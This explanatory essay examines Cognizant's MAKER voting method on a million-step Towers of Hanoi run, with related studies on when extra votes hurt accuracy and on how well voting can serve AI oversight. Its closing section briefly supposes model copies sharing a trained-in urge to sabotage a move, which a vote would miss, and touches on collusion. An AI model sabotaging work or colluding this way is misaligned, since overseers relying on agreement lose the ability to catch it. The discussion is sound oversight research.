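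The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Apple researchers had already given the puzzle to models that reason at length before they answer. Those models failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account of MAKER by Cognizant, the technology company that developed it.

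MAKER used fresh copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each copy received the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy alternated between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The copy had to reply with its move and the new position of every disk, which became the starting point for the next move.

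Copies kept voting until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues chose this lead with the gambler's-ruin formula, aiming for at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. They report error rates of around one in 1,000 for the model's shorter answers. If errors at that rate are independent, the formula gives these figures for the whole puzzle:

| Required lead | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of at least one wrong move |
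|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 1,050 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

### One perfect run

The real run had no wrong moves. Few moves needed a fourth vote, so nearly all the computation went into the first three votes on each move, or about 3.1 million calls. The shortest answers in the first round were 256 tokens long, so the run probably produced at least 800 million tokens. A looser rule, which accepts the first answer to reach three votes, would also have given a perfect result.

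Before the run, the team projected the cost for several models from their prices, error rates and typical answer lengths. The open-weights model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, but the team used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable, which matters over millions of calls.

One perfect run doesn't show that the next would also be perfect, since a system that fails half the time could also succeed on its first attempt. The pattern of votes is better evidence of reliability, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third vote, as the theory predicts.

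### Mistakes that more than one copy made

The team had checked beforehand whether copies tend to make the same mistakes. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong both times. This is limited evidence that errors are independent, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, the first run would contain only about ten mistakes. Even if the second run repeated each of them with probability 10%, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no repeats. Over the full million-step puzzle, repetition at that rate would make the first two votes both wrong on about 100 moves, compared with about one if errors were independent.

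The full run revealed shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted very long answers, and higher still when they repaired badly formatted ones.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. If every copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error on every move, the expected number of moves needing more than seven votes would be about 0.03 in the whole run. The correct move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some copies read the first peg's list correctly but mistook disk 14 for the top disk on the third peg, and moved disk 13 onto it.

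These copies misread the list in the same way and chose the same move. But when they wrote down the new positions, some put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end. MAKER treated these as two different answers, so the mistaken copies split their votes. If it had compared only the moves, their votes would have counted toward the same wrong answer. Both lists also placed a larger disk on a smaller one, so a short program that checked the rules of the puzzle would have rejected them.

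The team sampled more answers after the vote had ended, and the correct answer's lead kept growing. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes to deal with moves like this. For this move, listing the disks from top to bottom in some of the prompts might have been enough.

### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and queries another copy of the model. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, about 100 times as often as short ones. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and its reasoning went back and forth until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

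Answers that were too long or badly formatted were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding them still mattered because when one copy gets a move wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose that on one move, 60% of copies give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. But if 80% of the wrong answers are too long or badly formatted, and none of the right ones are, discarding them leaves 40 right answers for every 12 wrong ones. The wrong answer then wins only 2.6% of the time, though each valid vote on that move takes nearly two calls on average.

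In their first trials, Meyerson and colleagues used a program that tried to repair badly formatted answers. This saved calls to the model but let in more of the shared errors. Besides checking the format, the stricter program required the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it could reject some impossible answers. An overseer's opinion of an economic policy has no similar property for a program to check.

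Length is also a riskier signal outside puzzles. If eight copies approve a plan in two sentences and the ninth writes two pages about a flaw it found, a length limit discards the only warning. Before using such a limit, a developer should test whether long answers are less accurate, which requires questions with known answers.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Meyerson and colleagues say their method works only if, at each step, the right answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had already studied what happens when some questions don't meet that condition. They used up to 1,000 calls to GPT-3.5 for each of 500 factual claims. Accuracy rose at first as they added votes, and then fell.

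This happened because the set contained both easy and hard claims. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so adding votes made the group more reliable. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes the group was always wrong.

A simple case shows how the average can rise and then fall. Suppose that 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, so that a copy gets them right 85% of the time, and the rest are hard, so that it gets them right 40% of the time:

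| Copies voting | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 61% |

The first few extra votes help the easy questions more than they hurt the hard ones. After that, the easy questions have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of votes, which comes to about five here. (Their theorem about when accuracy rises and falls wrongly classes this case as one where more votes always help, because its proof has an inequality the wrong way round. The formula for the best number is right.)

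Choosing the number of votes that maximises average accuracy could be a bad policy for overseers. In the table, a vote of five is wrong on 68% of the hard questions, compared with 60% for a single copy. If mistakes on hard questions also do the most damage, the improvement on easy questions may not make up for them.

Chen and colleagues also tried discarding suspect answers. The language model judged whether each answer was correct, and only the answers it accepted were counted in the vote. Accuracy on the factual claims still rose and then fell, while accuracy on a set of physics questions fell and then rose. A model that gives a wrong answer will often judge that answer correct, so this kind of filter can keep the answers it should remove. MAKER's limits on length and format avoid that problem because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

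GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the effect on averages doesn't always appear in later tests. In the 2026 comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, a vote among nine answers beat a single answer on three of four question sets. Voting can still lower accuracy on some questions even when it raises the average.

### Hard moves in a shorter puzzle

Dividing a task into single moves doesn't guarantee that every move is easy. *LEAD* (2026) tested MAKER's voting rule, with the same lead of three, on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters have to swap places along a row. The puzzle takes only 168 moves with 12 counters on each side, but OpenAI's o4-mini had trouble at that size even with voting. Errors in Checkers Jumping cluster on a few hard moves, unlike in Towers of Hanoi, where the chance of error is low on every move.

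One hard move can ruin a run. Suppose the copies decide 167 moves perfectly, but on the last one 60% of them choose the same wrong answer. The run then fails 77% of the time if the winning answer needs a three-vote lead, and raising the required lead to five increases this to 88%. The formula for a million moves doesn't apply here because it assumes the same error rate for every move.

*LEAD* proposes combining evidence from several steps instead of deciding each step separately, and with this method o4-mini runs that otherwise failed at 12 counters succeeded. But with GPT-5.2 at 17 counters and a Qwen3 reasoning model at 16, copies agreed on wrong moves so often that the method's usual setting would have brought accuracy close to zero. These models are stronger than gpt-4.1-mini, and the task is far shorter than MAKER's, so the number of moves does not reliably predict whether voting will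 work.

### The same puzzle without voting

To have an even chance of finishing 20 disks, a model that makes every move alone can average no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested single models on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves requested grew. The results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate, which is encouraging because voting can remove random errors.

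Other mistakes recur every time. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) defines a model's "zero-error horizon" as the largest problem size up to which it solves every instance correctly. The definition assumes that the model's randomness is turned off, so all copies would normally fail on the same instances beyond the horizon. Adding randomness might produce some right answers, but the vote would be correct only if the right answer appeared more often than the most common wrong one.

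Models have improved quickly since these tests, and nobody seems to have published a result for a current leading model on 20 disks without voting. Such a result could be misleading if the model were allowed to run code, because a program of a few lines can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues didn't let their models run code because they wanted to know whether a language model could carry out a long series of steps.

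### From moving disks to judging plans

The copies in MAKER never had to decide how to solve the puzzle, because the prompt gave them a strategy. That strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, every vote could select the move the strategy prescribes, and the tower would still end up on the wrong peg. An overseer has to notice that sort of mistake, which is hard for a copy that sees only one move and the current positions. Cognizant describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and generating ideas as the next things to try.

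Meyerson and colleagues made a start on this in a smaller experiment on multiplication. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system then split the parts again, solved the smallest ones and voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is much closer to Christiano's question-answering tree, because the copies choose the sub-questions themselves. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of breaking it up, so a bad split is easier to recognise than in a question about policy.

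Exact matching is another advantage that most real work lacks. Even in Towers of Hanoi, it depends on the strategy that determines every move. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the same puzzle but accepts any legal sequence that gets the disks to the right peg, so good copies may propose different moves.

MAKER's results provide even less evidence about copies that discuss their answers, because its copies never read one another's reasoning. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a general theory of how errors spread between agents, but leaves ordinary debate out of its basic model because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

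The test also did not include a copy that was trying to cause harm. Meyerson and colleagues argue that running narrowly focused agents separately makes it harder for them to collude. But copies that share a flaw from training don't need to communicate to act alike. If every copy had learned to sabotage move 500,000 in the same way, the first three votes would agree.

If the overseers were people, each extra vote would also take another person, because someone who answers twice remembers the first answer. MAKER can always call a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the question. Its developers could also measure gpt-4.1-mini's error rate on 10,000 moves before the run because they already knew every right answer. Nobody has 10,000 correct verdicts on economic policy to show how often advisers are wrong, or which questions most of them get wrong. Without that information, a developer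 can't tell whether a lead of three votes is enough, or whether asking more advisers would only make a wrong verdict more likely.
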